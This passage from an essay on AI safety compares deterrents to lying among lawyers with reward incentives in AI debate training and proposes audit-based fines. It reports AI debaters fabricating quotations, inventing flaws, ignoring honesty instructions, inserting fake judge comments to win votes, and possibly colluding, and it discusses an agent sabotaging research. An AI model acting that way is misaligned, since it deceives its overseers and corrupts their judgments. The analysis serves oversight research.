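Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to find out why. People lied less when the researchers could see the true result on a computer, even though a double-blind procedure protected participants from any consequences. They lied more when a high result was common and a high claim therefore looked less suspicious. Raising the chance of the better result from 10% to 60% increased the share of people who lied by almost 30 percentage points. The evidence best fitted the explanation that people want to be honest and also want others to think they are honest.

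The second motive resembles concern for reputation, but it doesn't depend on future cases, so it might restrain even a lawyer on her last case before a judge.

However, Abeler and colleagues left out opponents, audits and anyone the lie might persuade, to study motives in isolation. Advocates face all three. Burdea and colleagues note that lying rates in some experiments with opposed interests come close to 80%, compared with about 20% in solitary tasks. In their own experiment, senders lied about roughly 80% to 90% of their bad hands, and at most three senders in any version of the game never misreported. They suggest that conflict may weaken people's reluctance to lie, or that participants saw bluffing as part of a card game.

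Lawyers might see their work in a similar way. Someone who would never cheat on a solitary die roll may feel that the job requires exaggerating for a client, especially when the lawyer on the other side is doing the same. The experts in Boudreau and McCubbins's study always lied when they were paid for errors and allowed to argue, which is consistent with this.

Wanting to look honest can also make people less truthful. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh had participants advise a decision maker who could choose either of two options or neither. Most were somewhat reluctant to lie. But when the decision maker suspected that an adviser earned more from one option, advisers who earned the same from both tended to recommend the other one, even if it was worse, because that advice looked more trustworthy. A lawyer would be doing much the same thing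 if she conceded a point she believed was sound so that the judge would trust her on the next one.

### Oaths without perjury

A witness's oath reminds her to be honest and makes perjury charges possible. Experimenters can test the effect of the reminder alone by asking people to swear to tell the truth, with no punishment for lying.

In *Truth-telling under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2018) invited participants to voluntarily sign a solemn oath before giving them a chance to lie. The oath halved falsehoods when the instructions used loaded language about lying, and had a weaker effect when the instructions were neutral. In both cases, people under oath took longer to decide whether to lie, which suggests the oath made them think about a choice they might otherwise have made automatically.

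*Who'll stop lying under oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on declaring income for tax in which the oath reduced the number of people who lied a little but not the number who lied habitually. The partial liars who responded to the oath became fully honest.

In *Dunnigan*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the oath and the threat of prison as a package. These experiments suggest that the oath has some value even without the threat, mainly for people already uneasy about lying. Deterring a determined perjurer would take the threat as well. A similar promise might restrain some more hesitant lawyers, although none of these experiments had the person under oath compete against someone else.

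### What the experiments leave open

Boudreau and McCubbins's fines differed from real penalties because the experimenter knew the answer and caught every lie, whereas courts and regulators catch few. If an auditor found only one lie in twenty, a $1 fine would cost a liar 5 cents per lie on average. The 50% check with a fine is closer to real life, but prosecutors and bar regulators catch far fewer than half of all lies.

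Nobody in these experiments stood to win a case worth 10,000,000. The small stakes are a stronger objection to the research on experts than to the research on conscience, where a 500-fold increase in payments changed little. The participants in the fine experiments were also all students at one university, and their statements were plainly true or false, so the experiments did not test fines for true but misleading statements like Bronston's.

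Most importantly, Boudreau and McCubbins never combined fines with an exchange of reasons, so their results can't show whether a penalty adds anything once a competent opponent can reply, which is what the two sides disagree about.

An experiment could test this by having pairs of experts debate in front of a listener, giving reasons and replying to each other, with each pair assigned to one of four conditions. The first group would have no rule about lying. The second would be told that false statements were forbidden but would face no fine. The third would be fined if a random audit of one debate in twenty found a lie. The fourth would be fined for every lie. Half of the problems should be too hard for listeners to solve alone. In half of the debates, the experimenter would assign each expert an answer to defend. In the other half, the experts would choose their own answers and earn money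 when the listener picked theirs.

Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 80% would take roughly 290 listeners for each of the 16 combinations, or about 4,640 people if each judged one debate. That sample is large for a laboratory study but manageable online.

If listeners chose equally well under all four rules, including on hard problems, rebuttal would be enough to protect decisions, even if many experts lied. If the bare ban worked as well as the certain fine, Boudreau and McCubbins's $1 fine probably worked by appealing to conscience, and would be a poor guide to how fines affect advocates without one. If only the certain fine helped, penalties could work in principle but would have little effect at realistic rates of detection. If experts who chose their own answers mostly told the truth without any fine, while experts assigned an answer lied, penalties would matter mainly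 for advocates assigned the wrong side.

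## What an AI debater loses when it lies

Fines and bans work on advocates who care about money or rules. Training changes an AI debater only through its reward, which comes mostly from the verdict. So whether the debater faces anything like disbarment or a judge's distrust depends on how training uses the verdict.

### The argument that nothing corresponds

Suppose a critic invents a flaw in a correct solution and wins some of the judge's votes. The critic earns its reward at once. If a researcher notices the invention the next morning, nobody takes the reward back, and the reward's effect on the model stays. Jeffrey Archer went to prison 14 years after he won his libel case with false evidence, but training has no equivalent of a late prosecution. The critic also has no licence, career or later case to protect.

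Training can even favour a lie that loses the debate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the training program chose one turn at random, had the model write several versions of it, and played each one through to a verdict. Methods of this kind generally make versions with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes eight critiques of the same correct solution. Four admit that the solution is right and get a reward of 0. The other four claim a flaw that isn't there, and each gets one of the judge's eight votes, for a reward of 0.125. The average reward is 0.0625, so training makes the false critiques more likely and the honest ones less likely, although all eight lost. The lie in the opening section, which raised the average reward by 0.02, would become more common in the same way.

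Self-play removes another possible penalty. When a judge catches a lawyer lying, the judge's distrust hurts her and helps her opponent. If she works in an office of 100 lawyers who share one reputation, the office loses something too. In self-play, one model writes both sides and the two rewards add up to 1, so the model earns the same total even if the judge catches the solver in a lie and gives the critic every vote.

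Distrust of a single role would not help much either. Suppose the judge came to discount all critics, and this lowered the reward for every critique by 0.05, whether it was true or false. Training would still reinforce whichever critiques received more reward than the others. A lawyer's reputation restrains her because her own lie causes the later loss, whereas the critic would lose the 0.05 whatever it wrote.

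### The argument that training is the penalty

The opposite argument is that training punishes lying more dependably than a bar regulator does. Whenever an opponent exposes a lie and the judge notices, the liar's reward falls. Nobody has to complain, bring charges or prove what the debater believed. A model also goes through many debates, while most lawyers never face a disciplinary panel. Unlike the threat of a perjury charge, a lower reward changes a model even if the model didn't foresee it.

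The opponent trains as well. In the opening example, an opponent who exposed the lie 20% of the time left the liar 2 points better off on average. If the opponent learns to expose it 30% of the time, the liar ends up 2 points worse off on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2), and training starts to remove the lie it used to encourage, without any added rule or fine.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of this argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and this one covers an imagined AI research agent that might sabotage an AI company's work from inside by reporting false results. It calls for a debate game in which no dishonest answer scores higher than an honest one, and enough training for both debaters to play it about as well as possible. The game's equilibrium concerns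 policies, meaning a model's settled way of playing every debate, rather than its moves in one debate. A policy of lying would therefore have to score higher than honesty on average, over all the questions the model faces, to be worth adopting.

The plan rules out less lying than it may seem to. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a debater that defends the right answer with a false argument could still count as honest. Their condition would also be met if a lie earned exactly as much reward as the truth.

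### Repeat play without a memory

Training resembles a lawyer's career in that habits matter more than single cases. Training will eliminate a bluff that wins one debate in a hundred and backfires in the rest. But reputation deters a lawyer because judges remember her, and a judge in AI debate usually has no memory of earlier debates.

The local specialist in the reputation example expected to lose almost ten times as much from a lie as she gained. If an AI debater earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a lie raises its average reward by 0.02, then telling that lie in every debate wins it about 20 extra debates in 1,000 and about 20,000 in a million. The judge knows nothing about earlier debates, so repetition multiplies the gain and never turns it into a loss. More debates only give a better estimate, during training, of whether the lie increases reward.

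| | Lawyer who often appears before the same judge | AI debater in self-play before a judge that never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent exposes the lie before the verdict | Lower chance of winning, and less trust in later cases | Lower reward in that debate |
| Somebody discovers the lie after the verdict | Less trust, and perhaps a fine or discipline | Nothing |
| Nobody discovers the lie | She keeps the gain | It keeps the gain, and similar lies become more likely |
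| Many more cases to come | Lying costs more | No change |

An undiscovered lie may do more lasting damage in training than in court, because a model that gets away with lying becomes more likely to do it again, while a lawyer may or may not. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such habits spread easily. When they trained on a fifth of their maths problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while each maths problem needs its own solution.

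### A judge that learns, and training that continues

Kenton and colleagues never updated their judge, so it could fall for the same trick at the end of training as at the start. If researchers instead checked a sample of debates every week and taught the judge which kinds of claim turned out to be false, invented quotations would probably win fewer votes. Court judges adapted in a similar way when they began to look up citations after lawyers cited cases that didn't exist.

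If the judge became more sceptical after a debater bluffed, lying would earn less reward, but only as it would against a better opponent. Training rewards each critique only for its own verdict, so this week's scepticism doesn't reduce the reward for last week's bluff. For distrust to work on a debater as it does on a lawyer, the judge would have to see the debater's earlier record, and designers would have to add up the reward over a series of debates.

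Somebody must also know which claims were false. As Kenton and colleagues point out, researchers who had the right answers could train on those and would not need a judge. At best, they could check a few debates thoroughly and hope that the judge applied the lesson to the rest.

Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training their research agent while the company uses it. Its answers and actions would go to debate, and the developers would periodically retrain the model on the results, with the same reward as before. This addresses a problem like that of a lawyer arguing her last case, who has fewer consequences to fear if she lies. Once training stops, no further updates shape a model's behaviour, so a model that behaved well only during training might stop doing so. With continued training, its conduct in any debate could still affect later updates.

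If training continued, the debater's reward would still come only from the debate. A false answer that survived the debate would earn full reward, and unless the reward function changed, the debater would keep that reward even if somebody disproved the answer a month later. Continued training would therefore expose the debater to verdicts for longer without adding any other penalty.

The plan also assumes that a few errors cannot do much harm. If the worst single decision could cost 1,000 and retraining happens after every 200 decisions, the company could lose up to 200,000 before any correction. That loss is tolerable if 100 million is at stake but not if only 300,000 is. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to low-stakes settings like the first, and they write that it is not strong with current techniques.

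Both debaters must also keep trying to win. Opposing lawyers who meet often may go easy on each other, and two copies of one model have more in common than any two lawyers. In a post about their experiments, Kenton and colleagues accept that AI systems with bad aims could easily collude to fool a judge. They propose starting with models that do not yet collude and training them so that each step discourages collusion, since a critic that lets a lie pass loses reward in that debate. Buhl and colleagues worry that a model might never try certain good counterarguments, so training could never reward them, and they do not yet know how to rule this out.

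### What training did to the solver

Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence that an opponent can train a model out of a dishonest habit. They trained the same model on competition-style maths problems in three ways. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when it had only a judge to persuade, 74.7% when a critic also argued against it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The judge model could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself.

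The 2-point gain is small and rests on three training runs without a critic and four with one. The team warns that its statistics overstate the certainty, because several attempts at the same problem are not independent evidence. More importantly, after the peak, the solver trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, because it was getting better at winning votes for wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy held up and the judge's votes stayed reliable for much longer.

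The solver that faced no critic learned to insert openly deceptive comments into its solutions, written as if they came from the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time once training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A solver trained alongside a critic did not do this late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

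The improvement seems to depend on an opponent that learns. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train were no better than no critic. Even a critic that trained seemed to stop improving. When the team matched versions of the two debaters from slightly different training stages, the solver seemed to plateau after about 40% of training and the critic after roughly the first quarter. A lie that the critic could not expose by then may have gone unexposed for the rest of the run.

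Reward training also overrode instructions to deceive. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers. At first the solvers obeyed, sometimes revealing the instruction in what they wrote. Later they ignored it, and their peak accuracy was about the same as that of solvers that had never received it. The team thinks this happened because solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win.

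### What training did to the critic

A solver can always win by being right, but a critic has no honest way to win when the solution is correct. In that case, the results are much less encouraging about whether training produces honesty.

The instructions for confirming correct solutions described the critic as an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth, and described misleading the judge as a direct failure of its role. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by late training. Kenton and colleagues found that it came to attack and nitpick in the same way as a critic instructed to present the strongest evidence against the solver.

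The "Honest Broker" instructions resembled a duty of candor with no disciplinary board to enforce it. Boudreau and McCubbins's students might have obeyed a rule with no penalty almost as readily as one backed by a small fine, but a small reward influenced this critic more than such a rule did. In a typical nitpick, the critic complained that the question did not say whether a number had to be real or complex. Such complaints rarely won a majority, but they occasionally won some votes, which was more than the critic could expect from honest agreement.

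El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) found the same weakness outside debate. They trained language models to compete for customers, voters and social media users in simulations. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The figures are relative increases, so they do not show how common deception was at the start.

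Kenton and colleagues do not regard a lying critic as a failure in itself. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer. Their post compares the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, and adds that it "may lie, and this would still be considered the correct operation". A real defence attorney is also partisan, but may not invent evidence.

The critic's behaviour disappointed the researchers. It made genuine criticisms, but it also wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw. In early runs without a length limit, it fooled the judge so thoroughly that the solver's accuracy collapsed. A lying critic is therefore harmless only as long as the judge can resist it.

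The critic and the solver are the same model, so an update that makes the critic better at bluffing also changes the solver. Discarding the critic is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the critic were a separate model. The post warns that a coding agent that is often rewarded for cheating could develop a general willingness to cheat. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for inventing flaws might become more willing to invent things elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues did not test for this. The solver's accuracy shows that its answers stayed right, but not how it would behave when a false statement earned more reward.

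A false critique is a lie only if the critic knew it was false. In a separate test, the team used the right answers to train the critic to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do so reasonably well. So the underlying model could tell good solutions from bad ones, although this does not prove that the critic did so while attacking them. When the team instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

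Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which critics learned to exploit a weaker judge with spurious critiques. The judge became less reliable during training, but the solvers still became more accurate. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because the model in the Wells experiment could already solve most of the problems before training. Both suggest that a solver's answers can improve even when the critic is dishonest.

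### When the judge does not check

Whether a lie is exposed depends on the judge as well as the opponent. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, which the judge had in front of it, or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. A lawyer who misquoted a document the judge was holding would run a great risk.

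The critic risked little because it had the last word. When the team let the solver reply, the judge stayed accurate for longer, and the solver's accuracy came close to what it had been with the stronger judge. But the critic kept bluffing, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Rebuttal helped the judge without making either debater more honest, much as it did when Boudreau and McCubbins let their experts argue.

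*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests the judge's role without any training. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model debated programming or logic problems and the weaker one judged. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so it could be honest whether the solution was right or wrong. With three of the pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

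The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its statements as claims to check. In the two pairs where the critic did not help, the judge verified the solution much less often after the critic had spoken, and took the critic's disagreement as testimony. Courts tell jurors that lawyers are not witnesses partly to prevent this mistake. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result means that adding an opponent can lead a judge to check less, which makes lying safer even though the opponent is there to expose it.

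*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructed its debaters to make winning their primary objective and to defend their assigned statement to the end without conceding. Its main finding is that people could still correct their judgments after hearing such debates, while weaker AI models did not. This is encouraging for rebuttal in general but less so for training, where an AI judge usually sets the reward because people could not read enough debates.

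### Arguing against one's own belief

Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If it is, lying hurts a debater's chances of winning, even if it faces no other penalty. To test this, researchers need to know what a debater believes as well as which answer is right.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models debate more persuasively when they argue for what they believe. The questions had no agreed answer, and most were moral dilemmas. The researchers asked four models each question five times, asked it again in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They treated these consistent answers as the models' beliefs, though they acknowledge that the method is fairly weak.

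The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own answer than when they argued against it. This supports the hope that lying itself puts a debater at a disadvantage. But the judge was another language model, and about 78% to 86% of the time it chose the same answer to a question whoever argued for it. If the judge usually shared the debaters' opinions, that alone would have made them win more often when they argued for their own answers.

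When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's belief, the model frequently gave up the advantage of arguing for its own belief and chose the judge's side. Another language model, comparing single arguments without knowing who had written them, rated those against the writer's own belief as clearer and more relevant. None of the four models was trained on these debates, so the disadvantage of arguing against a belief might shrink with practice, as the effort of lying does for people.

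### Counting lies instead of wrong answers

The debate-training studies measure how accurate judges are, not whether debaters lie. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that AI judges answered reading questions more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. It found no such benefit from training a single adviser to persuade the judge without an opponent. The study assigned debaters a wrong answer half of the time, so the judges improved even though they heard arguments for falsehoods.

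Kenton and colleagues asked their judge to decide only whether the final answer was right, so a solution with false steps could count as a success. They read transcripts, partly with automated help, and found that the critic made up claims. They don't report how often, so readers can't tell whether this became more or less common as the solver got better at answering.

Researchers could measure this directly by saving the model at ten points during training, having each version debate the same questions, and using a program to check quotations, sums and statements about the wording of the question. To separate lies from mistakes, they could then ask the version that made each false claim whether the claim is true, in private and with no debate to win. A false claim that the model rejects in private is a reasonable proxy for a lie.

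Estimating a 10% rate of false claims to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 claims at each stage, and more if many come from the same debates. The count would miss some deception, because a debater can win honestly and still slant what the judge learns, as Holland and colleagues showed.

Researchers could use the same set-up to measure how each lie affects the judge's vote, by replaying a debate from the same point, once with the false claim and once with an accurate one. Averaged over many debates, this would give the gain from a lie that the opponent misses (*g*), the loss from one that it exposes (*c*), and the rate of exposure (*q*). The opening formula has so far used only invented values for these. Repeating the test with a judge that researchers retrain halfway through would show whether the values change as the judge learns.

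If training deters lying as a penalty would, debaters should lie less once their lies are exposed more often than the break-even rate, and critics that face correct solutions should become more truthful along with solvers. If only solvers become more truthful, training makes debaters honest only where honesty can win, as the transcripts from Kenton and colleagues suggest. If lies become more common while answers become more accurate, the judge is reaching good verdicts even though debaters lose nothing by lying.

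## Adding penalties for lying to AI debate training

Designers can build something like a fine into an AI debater's reward. Kenton and colleagues already did this for length and format. A critique that ran over the word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. A debater that failed to produce its private reasoning in the required format got −1, whatever the judge had decided. A debater that had won every vote would therefore drop from 1 to −1, a loss 100 times the 0.02 that a debater gained by lying in the earlier example.

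The length penalty, together with an instruction to keep to the limit, changed how the critics argued and kept training stable. Without limits, long critiques overwhelmed the judge. A program can count the words in every critique perfectly with almost no computation, but no program can recognise every lie, so a penalty for lying would first require a way to detect it.

### Holding a debater to its story

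Irving and colleagues proposed that a debater who switches arguments should lose. In their holiday example, if Alice changes her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob wins because his answer, Bali, was enough to defeat Alaska. The rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument that a judge can follow. It also stops a liar from switching to a new story whenever the opponent exposes the old one.

The rule punishes honest corrections just as heavily. A debater that notices its own arithmetic mistake does better to defend it, just as a witness may stick to a lie for fear of a perjury charge. Irving and colleagues accepted that the rule would be unnatural in debates between people, but they had in mind fully trained debaters, which already use their best arguments and so have little to correct. Debaters that are still learning often make mistakes.

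In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe milder rules that a team at OpenAI developed in 2019 by having people debate physics problems. A debater may accept an objection and add it to its own argument, or challenge it and risk losing the whole debate over it.

The team also added a form of cross-examination, because dishonest debaters kept using vague wording to avoid being caught. In one problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floated in water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning supported the step being challenged.

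Under the new rules, the opponent can question a copy of the debater taken just after it made a claim. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent will attack later, so it can't choose a meaning for the claim that protects that step. If the copies keep giving one meaning, the opponent attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If they give different meanings, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater loses if compelling evidence shows that it lied or misled.

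AI models are easy to copy, so a debater can question a copy of its opponent that hasn't had time to prepare, whereas a lawyer has to question the same witness again after the witness has had that time. Barnes and colleagues reported that this kind of cross-examination looked promising in several examples, although they tested it with people, who could only imitate the copying. They thought that a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it. They also had not solved the problem of a false argument so large that the honest debater knows it contains an error but can't find it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that such arguments were not a significant problem when people debated reading questions with quoted evidence, but they may be a bigger problem on harder questions.

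The rules also let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest debater misspeaks in 2% of its answers, there is an 18% chance of at least one slip in ten answers. If it misspeaks in 10%, the chance is 65%. If a single contradiction decided the debate, honest debaters would often lose through bad luck. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this problem.

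*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a more ambitious version, in which debaters have tools for inspecting each other's internal workings. A debater could win by presenting evidence that its opponent was deceiving the judge. This could catch a liar whose answers were all consistent, but only if the tools could reliably detect deception inside a model.

### Making it cheaper to concede than to lie

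All of these rules make exposure more likely or more damaging, but a debater that is already losing still has little reason to stop lying. The online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a different scoring system to address this. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new argument would defeat the previous one if nobody answered it. If so, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater that concedes or says something unconvincing scores 0. Points add up over the debate, which may end at random after any turn.

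In the essay's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill, and one AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, so it gains 1 point and the first AI loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, so it gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second then concedes.

To see why the essay deducts 2 points for a defeated argument, suppose the penalty is *L* points. A lie that convinces the judge gains 1 point and loses *L* if the opponent later exposes it, so lying raises a debater's expected score when the chance of exposure is below 1/*L*. If *L* is 1, a liar can at worst lose the point it gained, and it keeps the point if the debate ends before the opponent replies. If *L* is 2, lying lowers the expected score once the chance of exposure exceeds 50%. Honesty is therefore the better choice against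 an opponent that can always refute the lie, as long as the chance of the debate ending after each turn is below 50%.

This creates an equilibrium in which both debaters are honest and concede when they hear a sound argument. Neither gains by lying, because the other would refute the lie. A debater that has already lost points for one lie also has no reason to tell another, since its earlier losses don't affect what it can gain next. In ordinary debate, a debater caught lying may keep attacking the honest side for even a slim chance of winning.

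The same scoring system can have worse equilibria. Suppose that every argument, true or false, has some reply that the judge would find convincing. An honest debater then risks losing 2 points every time it speaks, so it may do best to concede at once. Researchers couldn't learn from such a concession which side was right. Raising the penalty to 4 points would deter lies that opponents expose more than 25% of the time, but it would also deter true arguments that the judge wrongly considers defeated more than 25% of the time. Early concessions also give the debaters less practice at exposing lies.

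The AI safety researcher Vojtech Kovarik had already argued against scoring systems in which both debaters can lose. He imagined a debater that notices a serious but complicated flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater points out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but keeps quiet if it means that both debaters lose. More generally, debaters have a reason to go easy on each other when doing so raises their combined reward, much like opposing lawyers who let each other's doubtful statements pass.

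The essay's author replied that this was mainly a reason not to punish unclear debates, but later conceded that the essay gave little reason to prefer its scoring system. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell the honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws worked no better than training without a critic. Allowing draws is different from rewarding concessions, but the result suggests that making debates less competitive doesn't automatically help.

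The essay also claims that ordinary debate can't include outside penalties for lying, because one side is supposed to be dishonest and penalising it might stall training. This objection is good if designers assign one debater a false answer, but weaker if a debater can concede, because a penalty can then make conceding better than lying. Kenton and colleagues' length and format penalties also show that training can work when some of the reward doesn't depend on who wins the debate.

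### Rules of evidence and checked quotations

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Designers of AI debate could similarly train debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or have a separate program remove them before the judge reads the debate. For example, they could exclude fake comments from the judge, which Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to write when it faced no critic.

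Removing a forbidden argument may not deter a debater from trying it again. If the judge never learns about the attempt, as when Boudreau and McCubbins silently corrected their experts' lies, the debater loses only the words it used. A small deduction from its reward would penalize the attempt. Instructing the debater to be honest is unlikely to be enough, since Kenton and colleagues' critic came to ignore that instruction.

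Formatting rules can also do harm. Kenton and colleagues required a solver that faced no critic to write its answer in short numbered steps, and penalised it for breaking the format. Its accuracy peaked lower than without the rule and then fell rapidly, perhaps because the format distracted it from the maths.

Quotations are the easiest claims to check. Irving and colleagues required that anything debaters reveal from a source be genuine, and Barnes and colleagues let the judge trust that a debater's references reproduced earlier text correctly. A program can compare every quotation with its source, mark the false ones for the judge and deduct reward for each. The invented quotations that fooled Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge would have failed this check.

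A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose a solution says "it may look as though this step is invalid" and the critic quotes only "this step is invalid." The quotation passes, but the judge gets the opposite impression from the one the solver intended.

Small inaccuracies are even harder to police. A debater can pass on unrelated information by slightly altering the numbers it reports, so Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent discrepancies over successive rounds as well as for a large error in one. If a debater's reports are 0.008 too high in 100 successive rounds, the pattern is suspicious even though each report is within a tolerance of 0.01. The extra check means more work for the judge, and they claim only that it limits this particular strategy.

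### Fining lies that an audit finds

The closest counterpart to a court sanction would be a penalty for lies that auditors discover after the verdict. The auditors might be experts with plenty of time, no word limit, and access to tools that the judge lacks. The training program would withhold the reward for audited debates until the auditors had finished, so that the penalty and the verdict would affect the same training update.

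Auditors will sometimes flag honest statements by mistake, so honest debaters will pay fines too. The fine deters lying only to the extent that auditors flag lies more often than honest statements. Let *a* be the share of debates that they audit, *h* the share of lies they catch, *w* the share of honest statements they wrongly flag, and *F* the fine. Lying stops paying when

*a* × (*h* − *w*) × *F* > the average gain from the lie

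Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a lie raises the average reward by 0.02, as before. The other numbers are also invented.

| Debates audited | Lies caught | Honest statements wrongly flagged | Fine | Average extra cost of lying | Enough to deter the lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 1 | 0.0225 | Yes |
| 5% | 50% | 15% | 1 | 0.0175 | No |
| 5% | 50% | 15% | 2 | 0.035 | Yes |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 1 | 0.0125 | No |
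| 5% | 15% | 15% | 100 | 0 | No |

In the last row, auditors flag lies and honest statements equally often, so no fine could deter lying, however large.

Auditors may often flag honest statements as lies if they rely on what the debaters admit. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, reports how often models confessed to habits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. On four such habits, one Llama model falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. If auditors wrongly flagged honest statements at similar rates and still caught half of the lies, a fine of 1 would mean that lying added as little as 0.015 to a Llama debater's average fine and at least 0.023 to a Qwen debater's. The study's questions were about models' habits, not claims in a debate, but the difference between models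 shows why researchers would have to measure wrong flags separately for each one.

One response is to increase the fine for lying. A human liar can't pay more than she owns, and courts have other reasons to limit punishment. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that designers can make rewards for AI agents as large as they like without spending more money.

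With a larger fine, a debater would also learn more quickly not to lie. In the first row of the table, the expected penalty for lying exceeds the expected gain by only 0.0025. If each debate ends in a win or a loss at about even odds, chance will obscure such a small difference for many debates. It would take more than 80,000 debates with the lie, and as many without it, for the average difference to be as large as its standard error, a common measure of chance variation. With a fine of 5, about 140 of each would be enough.

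However, with a fine of 5, an honest debater would lose an average of 0.0125 per statement even if only 5% of honest statements were wrongly flagged. A debater that made ten true claims would lose 0.125, so it would learn to leave out true claims that added little to its chance of winning. The U.S. Supreme Court had a similar worry about honest witnesses in *Briscoe*.

The fine should also apply to each false claim separately. Suppose instead that a debater is fined 1 at most once per debate. Ignoring wrong flags, the first lie adds 0.025 to the debater's average fine. The second adds only 0.0125, because the auditors may already have caught the first, so the debater would gain more from the second lie than it would lose in fines.

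A larger fine is needed to deter false critiques when the solution is correct. A false critique earned 0.125 in the earlier example, and at the rates in the first row, the fine would have to be about 5.6 to cancel that gain.

A fine of that size would not necessarily deter valid criticism. If critiquing a wrong solution earns 0.7 on average, a critic would still do better to attack than to concede whenever it thought the solution had more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. But for the same reason, the fine would do little to stop a critic from presenting a faint suspicion as fact. Auditors could discourage that by checking whether the critic had exaggerated its confidence, though this would be harder than checking whether the claim was true.

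Debaters might also help police each other. In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, designers score agents on their reports about other agents, and can use those reports to set rewards that cancel whatever each agent would gain from misbehaving. This is something like a lawyer's duty to report a dishonest colleague, except that agents are rewarded for accuracy. The result holds only if agents have sufficiently different beliefs about each other. Bergemann and colleagues present it as a theoretical benchmark and say that current AI systems may not have such sophisticated beliefs.

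### If auditors can catch lies, why hold a debate?

A penalty for lying requires a person or system that can detect lies. But if auditors can tell which claims are false, they could tell the judge directly, and the judge would have little need for the debaters.

But a check that is too expensive to use every time can still be useful occasionally. Suppose the judge's verdict costs $1 and an audit costs $100. Auditing all of 1,000 debates would cost $100,000. Judging them all and auditing 5% would cost $6,000, and the debaters would risk a fine in every debate because they wouldn't know which ones the auditors would choose. Irving and colleagues planned a similar saving. They expected a trained model to predict the human judge's decisions in most debates, with people judging some of the same debates to check the predictions.

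Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) for checking computations that are too long for the judge to repeat. In the version that Holland and colleagues analyse, the judge checks a step only if the opponent disputes it. A debater that lies about one step in a million risks losing if its opponent can find that step, even though the judge checks no others.

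Cost doesn't fully answer the objection, though. Auditors who study 5% of the debates could also work out the right answers to those questions, and the designers could reward the solver for getting them right. Kenton and colleagues' solver did best when an answer key replaced the judge. So penalties are worth using only if they do more good than spending the same auditing time on finding right answers.

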